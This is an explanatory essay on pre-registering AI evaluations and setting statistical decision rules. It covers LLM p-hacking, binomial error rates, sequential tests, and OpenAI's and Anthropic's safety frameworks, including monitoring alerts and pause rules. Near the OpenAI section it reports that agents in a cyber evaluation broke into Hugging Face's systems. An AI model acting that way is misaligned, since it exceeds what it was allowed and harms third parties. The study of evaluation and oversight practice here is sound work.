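In a drug trial, the date on the plan is good evidence that the results did not influence it, because the patients' results did not exist yet. But anyone with access to an AI model can query it at any time. A tester could run several versions of an experiment in an afternoon, register the one with the best result that evening, and repeat it the next morning. The plan would be accurately dated, but it would not have stopped the tester from choosing the version by its result.

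The economist John Horton and colleagues doubt that registration helps much when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make registration more necessary, because cost no longer stops researchers from trying many versions. That is a good reason to want a commitment, but a date stamp alone does not provide one. Vaccaro's template therefore asks researchers to disclose their pilots and confirm that data collection has not begun. Both depend on honesty, although researchers take a greater risk by making a false statement on record than by saying nothing.

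Carro and colleagues suggest asking for feedback on the plan before testing. If an auditor requires even a small change, such as a different set of scenarios, a tester who has secretly finished the experiment has to run it again under new conditions.

Maria Thomas, Kristina Gligorić and Nihar Shah propose a stricter solution in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*. They want to prevent researchers who use a language model as a measuring instrument, for instance to classify documents, from adjusting the prompt until the classifications support a desired conclusion. Under their protocol, the researcher registers the full procedure and a rule for which future models are eligible, then runs the analysis on the first eligible model to come out. The researcher cannot have tuned the prompt to that model, because it was released after registration.

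Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks for which they knew the right answer. In one, a model judged whether each of 100 peer reviews was written by AI. The reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so presumably none were. In the other, a model read food diaries for 100 pairs of consecutive days and judged on which day the person had eaten fewer calories. There was no diet or treatment between the two days, so the model should have picked the second day about half the time.

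They tried 11 configurations, which differed in wording, examples, grouping of items and sampling settings, on 20 models from four companies. They counted a result as manipulated if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the second day in at least 53% of the pairs. Then they checked whether the same configuration also reached the threshold on the next model released. It failed in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews (73.9%) and 32 of 44 for the diaries (72.7%).

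Most of this evidence came from models that were already available at registration. The registered test used the seven configurations that had produced manipulated results on GPT 5.4, the last model before registration, this time on Grok 4.20, the first eligible model afterwards. Six of the seven failed to carry over. With only seven cases, the 95% interval for the true failure rate runs from about 49% to 97%, and it would be wider if it accounted for six of the seven configurations using the same diaries.

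In the diary task, 44 of 184 usable combinations of model and configuration (24%) reached the threshold. Configurations that reached it on one model did so again on the next in 12 of 44 cases (27%), so a configuration that had worked once was barely more likely to work again than any other. Thomas and colleagues deliberately set the threshold low. They note that a conventional significance test on 100 pairs would require 59%, and at most two of the 44 manipulated results reached that level. Much of what the protocol blocked in this task was probably noise, and a fresh measurement of almost any kind might have blocked it too.

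The review task gives better evidence that manipulation can persist. Only 23 of its 197 combinations (12%) reached the threshold, but 6 of those 23 (26%) carried over to the next model. So some prompts seem to push several models in the same direction, and waiting for a new model does not fully protect against them.

Registering a configuration in advance matters as much as testing it on a new model. On the diary task, Grok 4.20 reached the threshold under three configurations, two of which had not reached it on GPT 5.4. A researcher who waited for the new model without registering a configuration could have picked one of them after seeing the results. Four of the six models released after registration had at least one configuration that reached a threshold.

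Researchers might also register many configurations privately and later reveal only the one that succeeded. Thomas and colleagues point out that AsPredicted, a registration site, blocks near-duplicate entries, and that the Open Science Framework makes registrations public after a set period. Waiting for the next eligible model adds little delay. A researcher who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited 14.5 days on average.

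The tester of the office assistant can't use this protocol directly, because the company wants results for the assistant it plans to deploy. But the tester can apply the same idea to the scenarios. If a colleague writes them after registration, or keeps them sealed until then, the tester can't have tuned the prompt or the scoring to them.

### Whether registration has worked elsewhere

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later. The fall coincided with the opening of the American trial register in 2000. But other things changed over the same decades, such as ordinary care for heart patients,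 which improved and left new treatments less room to help. A before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the fall registration caused.

In *An excess of positive results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared ordinary psychology papers with Registered Reports from the same period. For a Registered Report, a journal reviews the plan and provisionally accepts the paper before the results exist. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of 71 Registered Reports, compared with 96% of 152 ordinary papers. Some of the gap may arise because researchers choose Registered Reports for hypotheses they doubt.

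Ordinary pre-registration, in which researchers file their own plan, looks much weaker. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2024), in *Preregistration in practice*, compared 193 pre-registered psychology studies with 193 similar unregistered ones. The pre-registered studies had larger samples and more often included a calculation to justify the sample size. However, they did not report fewer positive results or smaller effects. Vaccaro cites the paper as part of the early evidence for smaller effects, but it does not support that claim.

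These results are consistent with the view that enforcing a plan matters more than filing it. A journal that runs Registered Reports reads the plan, agrees to publish even a null result, and later compares the paper with the plan. A plan that authors file on their own may be vague, and often nobody checks it. The studies do not prove this explanation, because the groups also differed in who chose each format. Even so, the company has a reason to have someone outside the testing team hold the plan and compare it with the final report.

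The retraction of a prominent paper shows why somebody has to check a study against its pre-registration. Protzko and colleagues (2023) reported in *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* that new findings replicated well when laboratories used large samples, pre-registration and open methods. The journal retracted the paper in 2024, partly because the researchers had not pre-registered the analyses behind the main claim, although the paper said they had. The retraction removes a well-known piece of evidence that pre-registration improves replication, though it does not show that pre-registration fails to do so. Critics found the problem only because they had registered documents to compare with the paper.

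### Can a plan repair a weak test?

Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues (2020), in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, argue that psychology's main problem is weak theory. A statistical test provides little evidence about a theory that does not clearly imply the prediction being tested, and writing the prediction down earlier does not strengthen the link between theory and prediction. A strong theory already limits which analyses make sense, so registration adds little. They also worry that researchers will treat registration as a sign of quality and neglect the harder work of improving their theories.

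The office assistant's tester might likewise write 100 polite, unhurried requests because they are easy to write, while in real offices the assistant breaks the rule mainly when a manager is impatient. Even a perfectly registered test would then underestimate how often the assistant breaks the rule in practice.

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn argue in *Pre-registration is a game changer* (2021) that pre-registration, like random assignment, is valuable even though it is neither necessary nor sufficient for credible science. Carro and colleagues add that testers who write a plan before paying for data may notice in time that their tasks fail to measure an important ability.

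The objection also has less force when a test depends little on theory. The office tester wants to estimate a rate and compare it with a limit. Reporting only the best of five rounds biases that estimate whether or not anyone has a good theory of why assistants break rules. Szollosi and colleagues are right that registration can't show that the scenarios resemble real work. The tester therefore needs separate evidence for that, such as a comparison with a sample of real requests, but I don't see this as a reason to skip registration.

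### What AI evaluators disclose so far

The 0.0% that *Evaluation Cards* reports for its registration field may result from how the project collects its data. The project fills most fields automatically from published descriptions and shared records of test results. The other field at 0.0% records whether a benchmark is still maintained, and the database has that information only if a developer volunteers it. If the registration field works the same way, the zero means only that nobody has submitted a link.

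The database holds 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a measure. The temperature is missing for 93.9% of them, and the limit on output length for 95.6%. For tests of agents, the plan and the limits on the agent's work are missing in every case. Some of these details may exist in documents that the database doesn't cover. Where no document reports them, a reader can't tell whether a developer changed the settings between tests, let alone whether the developer chose them in advance.

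These gaps matter when organisations report different scores. In 181 cases, more than one organisation had reported results for the same model on the same measure, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold. The threshold doesn't account for sampling error, so some of these differences may be noise, but without the settings nobody can distinguish noise from a difference in method.

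McCaslin and colleagues developed their standard with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Many of its questions match the fields of a plan. Developers should state the number of items, the scoring method, the exact model version, the elicitation methods and the number of runs. They should also state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, what evidence would show that their conclusion is wrong, and whether they registered those conditions beforehand. Developers should also report how much time the team had to interpret the results before release and whether anyone seriously disagreed with the interpretation.

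The standard covers only the quality of the report, so a developer who registered nothing can satisfy the question about registration by saying so. That answer is still useful to readers, who then know that the developer may have written the stated conditions after seeing the results.

### Changing the plan

A plan may have to change because of an unforeseen problem, such as the provider withdrawing the model halfway through or a tool breaking. Vaccaro allows changes if the tester discloses and explains them, as do Carro and colleagues. A change recorded with its date and reason is called an amendment. The tester should also record which results they already knew when they made the change, since a change made without knowing the results can't have been chosen to improve them.

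For *Legal Is Not Good*, Lucca (2026) wrote a small strategy game and tested how well cheap AI models played it on maps set aside for the final test. Lucca's plan included a prediction for each main question. One was that small language models restricted to legal moves would beat a player that moved at random. One of these models won only 10% of its 50 games against the random player and lost 74%. Lucca reported the prediction as refuted and left it unchanged.

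Over two days, Lucca amended the plan eight times. One amendment added a rule that had been missing from the instructions to the language models. Lucca noticed this on practice maps and corrected it before those models played any test game, so the correction could not depend on their test results. Another amendment recorded that a planned set of 500 games had stopped after 126. Six minutes later, when 12 games of each match-up had finished, a further amendment extended only some of the match-ups because, Lucca explains, the others were already one-sided. This reason is reasonable and openly stated, but the choice of which match-ups to continue still depended on the results so far. Giving a date and a reason lets the reader see this but does not restore the error rates of the original plan.

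Lucca also had to discard a set of games because the accounts that paid for the models ran out of credit partway through. The plan required a complete rerun and a report of both attempts. The paper describes the failed attempt but leaves out its scores, so a reader can't check whether the rerun changed the results. Lucca kept the plan in a personal code repository and rewrote part of its history before publication to remove the game results, while keeping the dates. Nothing suggests the dates are wrong, but an independent registry would be better evidence for them.

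Suppose the tester of the office assistant discovers after the first round that the judge misses confidential text pasted into the body of a message. The amendment should describe the fault, state that the first round's result was already known and give the corrected instructions for the judge. The tester then scores the first round with both versions of the judge, reports both counts and uses the corrected version from then on. The tester should also look for harmless messages that the judge marked as violations, so that the corrections do not all push the count the same way.

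## Setting the rule that turns results into a decision

The sample plan for the office assistant left only the decision rule open. Before the first round, the tester has to settle what the company will do after each possible count of violations.

### The parts of a decision rule

A rule starts with the quantity measured. For the office assistant, this is the number of violations in 100 scenarios, counted by the plan's scoring rule. If the quantity is vague, the threshold means little. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) describes an example from Anthropic's published account of its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had measured how much the model helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25%, and the threshold for significant additional risk was five times that, or 125%. Anthropic did not publish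 the range of possible scores, so readers could not tell which results would have counted as dangerous.

To set the threshold, the company next decides that a violation rate of 2% is acceptable and a rate of 8% is not. It would accept either verdict for rates in between. The threshold has to be lower than 8 violations in 100, because the count often falls below the true rate by chance. If the tester flagged the assistant only at 8 or more violations, an assistant with a true rate of 8% would pass about 45% of the time. The gap between the unacceptable rate and the threshold is the *safety margin*.

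The margin also has to cover differences between the test and real use. Suppose an assistant breaks the rule in 8% of real requests but only 6% of test scenarios. A tester who flags an assistant at 5 violations would then miss it 28% of the time, instead of the 9% expected if the scenarios matched real use. For a similar reason, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for judging how dangerous its models are, treats any one-time attempt to bring out a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what people may later get from it.

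Some counts are too close to the threshold to justify either verdict, so a rule can include a band for inconclusive results. The tester might clear the assistant at 3 or fewer violations and flag it at 7 or more. A count of 4 to 6 would lead to a second round of 100 fresh scenarios, where the tester flags the assistant at 5 or more. This rule has a false alarm rate of 1.1% and a miss rate of 6.1%, compared with 5.1% and 9.0% for a single round that flags at 5. An acceptable assistant would need the second round only 14% of the time. The rule also has to cover what happens during the second round. If the company gives the assistant to its staff then, an inconclusive result has the same effect as clearing it.

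The company then assigns an action to each verdict. It gives a cleared assistant to the staff and holds back a flagged one until the developer has changed it and the new version has passed its own evaluation. The company also states in the rule who may override a verdict. This could be a director who is not responsible for the launch, provided the director explains the decision in writing before the release and the tester's report includes the original verdict.

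### Error rates for one round

If the scenarios are independent, the number of violations follows the binomial distribution. The probability of exactly k violations in 100 scenarios, at a true rate of p, is

P(k) = [100! / (k! × (100 − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(100 − k)

At a true rate of 2%, the probabilities of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 violations are 13.3%, 27.1%, 27.3%, 18.2% and 9.0%. They add up to 94.9%, so a tester who flags at 5 or more will raise a false alarm 5.1% of the time. At a true rate of 8%, the tester will see 4 or fewer violations, and so miss the problem, 9.0% of the time. The same calculation gives the error rates for other thresholds.

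| Flag at this many violations or more | False alarms (true rate 2%) | Misses (true rate 8%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32.3% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 14.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 5.1% | 9.0% |
| 6 | 1.5% | 18.0% |
| 8 | 0.1% | 44.7% |

With 100 scenarios, no threshold makes both errors rare. If the true rate is 5%, a tester using a threshold of 5 will flag the assistant 56% of the time. This is tolerable only because the company could accept either verdict at that rate. If it could not, it would have to set the acceptable and unacceptable rates closer together, and the tester would need more scenarios to tell them apart.

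### Combining three rounds

If a tester runs three rounds of 100 fresh scenarios each and flags any round with 5 or more violations, the tester still has to state in the plan how to combine the three verdicts into one decision.

Under an "any round" rule, one flagged round is enough to flag the assistant, so an assistant passes only if all three rounds clear it. An acceptable assistant passes with probability 0.949³, or 85.5%, which makes the false-alarm rate 14.5%. An unacceptable assistant passes with probability 0.090³, or 0.07%.

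Under a "two of three" rule, the overall decision is a false alarm only if at least two of the three rounds give false alarms. Exactly two can do so in three ways, so the probability is 3 × 0.0508² × 0.9492 + 0.0508³, or 0.7%. Using the 9.0% miss rate instead of the false-alarm rate in the same formula gives a 2.3% probability of an overall miss.

| Rule for three rounds | False alarms | Misses |
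|---|---|---|
| Any round flagged | 14.5% | 0.07% |
| Two of three flagged | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| All three flagged | 0.01% | 24.7% |
| 14 or more violations in all 300 scenarios | 0.3% | 0.8% |

The "any round" rule has about as many false alarms as a single round that flags at 4, but far fewer misses. The last rule in the table, which uses the total, has fewer false alarms and fewer misses than "two of three", because a vote doesn't take into account how far each count is from the threshold. With counts of 4, 4 and 9, only one round reaches the threshold, although 17 violations in 300 would be very unusual for an assistant with a true rate of 2%. The advantage of a vote is that one faulty round can't flag the assistant by itself, whereas 14 spurious violations from a broken tool in one round would be enough to flag it under the total.

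These figures assume independent rounds. Suppose 16% of requests lead to a violation half the time and the rest never do, which gives an overall rate of 8%. If the tester uses the same 100 scenarios in every round, a set that happens to contain few risky requests lowers all three counts. The chance that every round misses the assistant then rises from 0.07% to about 1.1%.

### Letting the cost of errors choose the rule

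To choose between rules, the company has to compare the harm from a false alarm with the harm from a miss. It can do this by calculating the expected cost of each rule:

expected cost = P(acceptable) × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm + P(unacceptable) × miss rate × cost of a miss

Suppose a false alarm costs the company $20,000 in delay and extra checks, while a miss costs $400,000 in leaked prices and lost customers. From past experience, the company expects one assistant in five to be unacceptable. With a single round, the expected cost is about $8,000 if the tester flags at 5, $5,200 at 4 and $6,100 at 3. A threshold of 4 is therefore best, even though it produces nearly three times as many false alarms as a threshold of 5.

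Excluding the cost of testing, the expected cost over three rounds is about $1,960 for "two of three" and about $2,380 for "any round". But if a miss would cost $2 million, perhaps because the files belong to a large client, "any round" becomes the cheaper rule, at about $2,600 compared with about $9,300 for "two of three".

The two rules cost the same when a miss costs about $490,000, so the company only needs to judge whether a miss would cost more or less than that. The break-even point rises to about $1.1 million if the prior probability that an assistant is unacceptable is only one in ten.

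The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the company does in response to a flag. Two more weeks of checks do less harm than cancelling a product, so a company can flag more readily when the response is mild. This helps explain how two AI companies have handled inconclusive evidence.

### OpenAI and the danger it could not rule out

The *Preparedness Framework* covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards against severe harm before release, and a model that reaches Critical needs them during development as well.

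In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

No test score corresponds directly to these definitions. OpenAI therefore sets "indicative thresholds" on its automated tests in advance, and a model that reaches one may have reached High or Critical. A group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, then reviews the results and all other evidence. It can conclude that the model has reached High or Critical, conclude that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", such as testing by outside experts. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. The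 board can reverse that decision.

OpenAI also promises to start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. It has repeatedly acted on such partial evidence. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold in biology, it announced stronger safeguards and more testing. In February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, a classification it described as precautionary.

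On August 7, 2026, while testing a model called Astra, OpenAI stated in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and extended its monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent.

OpenAI then gathered more evidence, which its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen that material in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also had Astra attack a well-defended browser and operating system, and it built working attacks on both. On September 1, OpenAI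 classified Astra as Critical, the first of its models at that level.

In effect, OpenAI treated the August 7 result as inconclusive, applied a protective default, and kept testing until it could reach a verdict. The action that verdict requires is less clear. Under the framework, OpenAI has to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet "a Critical standard". The 2025 document details security practices for High models but contains no such standard for Critical ones. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but in late October, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still cited the April 2025 version when reporting that a second model had reached that level.

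OpenAI therefore had to work out what the standard required while judging whether Astra's safeguards were good enough. It stopped some training for two weeks and held back a large training run until August 28, partly because agents in one of its cyber evaluations had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. But it continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. Whether this amounted to halting development depends on when OpenAI had specified the standard, which outsiders can't check. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had already objected that the framework fell short of a real commitment because OpenAI did not state how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

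OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a more exact default for the company's monitoring system, which sends a top-priority alert when a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary during training or testing. If staff can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue.

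By November, OpenAI also required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

### Anthropic's move away from fixed thresholds

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, began as a set of if-then commitments. If a model exceeded a given capability level, Anthropic would apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3 was meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain weapons such as dangerous pathogens. Its safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and stronger protection against theft of the model.

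In May 2025, Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out the risk, though it had not concluded that the model had crossed the threshold. Ho and Berg quote the company as calling this a "precautionary and provisional action".

Ho and Berg reviewed the biological risk tests of eight AI companies and considered the precaution largely justified, although they did not find strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons. They also pointed out that failing these tests is more informative than passing them. A model that fails a set of questions about laboratory problems probably adds little danger, but a model that passes may still be of little use to someone who lacks practical skills or a laboratory. By 2025, models were passing most of the public tests, so those tests could no longer justify clearing a model, though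 they could not establish that it was dangerous either.

Anthropic (2026) gave this difficulty as one reason for rewriting the policy that February. It had found capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than expected, and it described a "zone of ambiguity" in which a model had clearly approached a threshold but might not have passed it. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. It also supported a long laboratory trial with human participants, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available before such studies finish.

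Anthropic's two other reasons were that governments had shown little interest in requiring strict safeguards, and that a company acting alone might find the safeguards for more capable models impossible to achieve. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, adds a reason that concerns the rule itself. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause.

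The new policy keeps the ASL-3 safeguards, but Anthropic no longer implies that it will pause if it can't keep the risk acceptable. It now presents many of the stricter measures as recommendations for the whole industry. One is that developers make a "strong argument" that their models will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic also commits to publishing a list of safety goals, which it does not regard as binding, and regular Risk Reports that assess the overall danger from its models.

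The earlier comparison of false alarms and misses helps explain why ambiguity led Anthropic to act in 2025 but to loosen its policy in 2026. A company that acts whenever it can't rule out a danger has, in effect, set a very low threshold, so it will raise many false alarms. This is reasonable when each one does little damage, and Anthropic reports that it could apply ASL-3 on its own at reasonable cost. At higher levels, a false alarm could mean a long pause while competitors continue, so the same default would be much more damaging to the company. But a missed danger would also be worse, because more capable models can do more harm. Ambiguous evidence alone therefore doesn't favour a looser rule at those levels. The case for one depends on how the company weighs its own delay, and the effects of falling behind, against the harm a missed danger could do.

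### Binding rules or judgement

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues for binding rules. He writes that, for outsiders, the main purpose of the old safety levels was to make Anthropic keep its promises even when that proved expensive, or admit that it had not. In his view, a company that only has to make a strong argument can always convince itself if the release matters enough to it. He also asks who decides whether an argument is strong, since even readers who trust Anthropic to judge its own case may not trust every other AI company to do the same. He accepts that a government veto has its own dangers, but he wants concrete requirements until someone finds a process that people can trust.

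Anthropic argues that its policy should be flexible because nobody can write good requirements several generations of models in advance. It could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

Williams and Freund compare three options for a company that can't meet its own conditions. It can pause and fall behind. It can keep the promise but invoke an exception, which gives it a reason to argue that its model adds little risk. Or it can drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third because they would rather a company be honest about its constraints than keep commitments it won't follow. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and its old policy allowed it to relax its safeguards if competitors did not adopt similar ones.

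They acknowledge a drawback, however. A pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic considered the danger serious. People will not react the same way to a report that finds the risk unacceptably high but still justifies release.

Mowshowitz is right that a company with a flexible rule can persuade itself to clear a model. But a company can also escape a rigid rule by rewriting it, as Anthropic did, or by declining to find that a model has crossed the threshold. Both problems arise because the company that wants to release the model also interprets the results and controls the rule. Precise wording makes a breach easier to see, but it doesn't remove that conflict of interest.

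An independent judge would address this more directly, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic goes very far toward having one. OpenAI's chief executive makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. Anthropic requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve a Risk Report if the decision to proceed depends partly on how little risk the model adds to what others already pose. It requires outside review only if a model is extremely capable and Anthropic judges that it has removed significant parts of the report before publication. Mowshowitz would require the board and the trust to approve any substantial increase in capability.

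The ambiguity that Anthropic describes is a weaker argument against binding rules than it may seem, because a rule can specify in advance what happens when the evidence is inconclusive, as OpenAI's 30-minute limit does. This default can be binding even if the final verdict requires judgement. It is harder to answer the objection that a company's own rules don't bind its competitors.

OpenAI has since proposed to address that problem with safety standards that all developers would share. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), companies would have to show that they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to exceed an agreed capability limit. OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the limits.

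It suggests basing them on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, together with other tests. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Until developers agree on a quantity that others can measure, they can't apply a shared threshold consistently.

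## How many rounds to run and when to stop

After writing down a decision rule, the tester of the office assistant still has to decide how much testing to do. The simplest plan fixes the number of rounds. Other designs let the tester stop early when the results are one-sided, which uses fewer scenarios but takes more planning. If the tester looks at the results and then decides whether to continue, with no rule for that decision, the error rates in the plan no longer hold. This practice is called *optional stopping*.

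### A fixed number of rounds

In a fixed design, the tester chooses the number of scenarios and the threshold in advance, runs every scenario and applies the threshold once, so the cost is known from the start. The company can choose the number of rounds by comparing the cost of one more round with the cost of the errors it would prevent. The table uses the previous section's figures: a false alarm costs $20,000, a miss costs $400,000, and one assistant in five is unacceptable. Each row pools all the scenarios and uses the cheapest threshold.

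| Rounds of 100 fresh scenarios | Flag at | False alarms (true rate 2%) | Misses (true rate 8%) | Expected cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 14.1% | 3.7% | $5,200 |
| 2 | 8 | 4.9% | 0.8% | $1,400 |
| 3 | 12 | 1.9% | 0.2% | $450 |

A second round is worth up to about $3,800, a third about $1,000, and a fourth at most $450. If 100 fresh scenarios cost $1,500 to write, run and check, the company should plan two rounds.

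The drawback is that the tester has to run all 200 scenarios even if the assistant breaks the rule eight times in the first 40, which already settles the verdict.

### What unplanned looks do

Suppose the tester wants to know whether an update changed the assistant's behaviour and compares the old and new versions over five rounds of equal size. After each round, the tester calculates a p-value from all the data so far and announces a difference if it is below 0.05. If the two versions behave alike, each of these tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance that at least one of the five gives a false alarm is about 14%. (It would be 23% if the tests were independent, but each one reuses the data of those before it.)

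With ten looks the figure is about 19%, and with twenty it is about 25%. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a tester who checks after every item and keeps going indefinitely is certain to find a p-value below 0.05 eventually. This can happen without bad faith, if the tester stops when the result looks conclusive and carries on when it doesn't.

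*Rejection odds and rejection ratios* (2016) gives a similar example, in which a researcher adds small batches of data, up to four, until the p-value falls below 0.05. According to the paper, anyone who relies on error rates has to include the stopping rule in the analysis, and leaving it out "is really no better than making up data".

### Planned interim looks

Clinical trials limit false alarms from repeated looks at the data by requiring stronger evidence at each look. In 1977, Stuart Pocock proposed using the same lowered p-value threshold at every look. In 1979, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a threshold that starts out extremely strict and relaxes towards the end. For five equally spaced looks, both schemes keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%.

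| Look | Pocock: stop if p is below | O'Brien–Fleming: stop if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0158 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.0158 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.0158 | 0.0084 |
| 4 | 0.0158 | 0.0226 |
| 5 | 0.0158 | 0.0413 |

For a 90% chance of detecting a difference of a given size, the tester needs to plan for about 21% more scenarios than a fixed test would need with Pocock's limits, or about 3% more with the O'Brien–Fleming limits. If the difference is real and of that size, the tester will use, on average, a little over two thirds of the fixed test's scenarios with Pocock's limits and about three quarters with O'Brien–Fleming. If there is no difference, testing nearly always runs to the end, so the tester runs the extra scenarios for almost no benefit.

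Pocock's scheme therefore suits a test in which a large difference is plausible and each round is expensive, for instance because experts have to read every transcript. O'Brien–Fleming suits a tester who expects to finish all five rounds and wants to stop early only for a very large difference. It also has the advantage that a final p-value of 0.03 counts as a finding. Under Pocock's scheme it doesn't, which a manager who has paid for five rounds may find hard to accept.

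The tester has to fix the number and spacing of the looks in advance. A later refinement, alpha spending, relaxes this requirement by fixing how quickly the tester may use up the 5%. The limits in the table also assume that scores are roughly normally distributed. When the data are a handful of violations, the tester should calculate the limits from the binomial distribution, as in the two-round rule of the previous section.

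### Wald's test on the office assistant

Wald's sequential probability ratio test lets the tester check the results after every scenario. The tester first fixes the acceptable rate (2%), the unacceptable rate (8%), the false-alarm rate (5%) and the miss rate (10%). The tester then keeps a running likelihood ratio, which starts at 1 and compares a true rate of 8% with one of 2%.

1. A violation multiplies the ratio by 0.08/0.02 = 4.
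2. A clean scenario multiplies it by 0.92/0.98 = 0.939.
3. The tester flags the assistant when the ratio reaches 0.90/0.05 = 18.
4. The tester clears the assistant when the ratio falls to 0.10/0.95 = 0.105.
5. Between those limits, the tester runs another scenario.

The limits work because any series of results that ends in a flag is at least 18 times as probable at a rate of 8% as at 2%. A tester who flags 90% of assistants with the 8% rate can therefore flag at most 90%/18, or 5%, of those with the 2% rate. The same argument in reverse gives the limit for clearing.

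After 36 clean scenarios in a row, the ratio is 0.103 and the tester clears the assistant. Three violations in the first ten scenarios bring the ratio to about 41, which is more than enough to flag the assistant. Each violation offsets about 22 clean scenarios, so the tester can work out the whole rule before testing and print it on a card.

| Violations so far | Clear after this many scenarios | Flag if the latest violation came no later than scenario |
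|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | never |
| 1 | 59 | never |
| 2 | 82 | never |
| 3 | 105 | 23 |
| 4 | 128 | 46 |
| 5 | 151 | 68 |

On average, the test needs about 61 scenarios for an assistant with a true rate of 2% and about 54 for one with a rate of 8%. A single round of 100 scenarios that flags an assistant at 5 or more violations has similar error rates. Wald's limits are slightly cautious here because the last violation usually pushes the ratio well above 18. The test's actual error rates are therefore about 3.1% for false alarms and 9.9% for misses.

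Testing takes longest when the true rate is between 2% and 8%. At about 4.4%, where the ratio has no tendency to rise or fall, it takes about 87 scenarios on average. The test has no fixed maximum length, and about 15% of acceptable assistants would still be under test after 100 scenarios. The plan therefore needs a cap and a verdict for cases that reach it. A cap of 200 would affect about 1% of assistants at either 2% or 8%, so it could add no more than about one percentage point to either error rate.

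The order of the scenarios matters more than in a fixed design. If they are sorted by topic and the first 36 are meeting invitations, the tester will clear the assistant before it has handled a confidential file. The tester has to shuffle the scenarios first and use each one only once, since reruns of the same scenario are not independent.

Early stopping also distorts the estimated rate. An assistant flagged after three violations in ten scenarios has an observed rate of 30%, but its true rate may well be 8%. A company that wants to estimate the rate as well as learn whether it exceeds a threshold should run a fixed number of scenarios or use a method that corrects for stopping.

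Wald's test also works in rounds, with the tester checking the ratio only after each batch of 100. After the first batch, the tester clears the assistant if there are 2 or fewer violations, flags it if there are 7 or more, and runs another batch if there are 3 to 6. This is almost the same as the rule with an inconclusive band in the previous section.

### Evidence as a gambler's winnings

Wald's guarantee depends on following the stopping rule, but a budget may run out, or a manager may ask for another 50 scenarios after a close result. An *e-process* is a running measure of evidence that keeps its false-alarm guarantee in such cases.

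Formally, an e-process is a series of non-negative numbers calculated as the data come in. If the hypothesis under test (the null hypothesis) is true, its expected value is at most 1 whenever the tester stops, provided that the decision to stop uses only what the tester has seen so far. A result called Ville's inequality then limits how often it can mislead:

P(the e-process ever reaches 1/α, if the null hypothesis is true) ≤ α

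For a 5% false-alarm rate, the tester flags the system if the e-process ever reaches 20.

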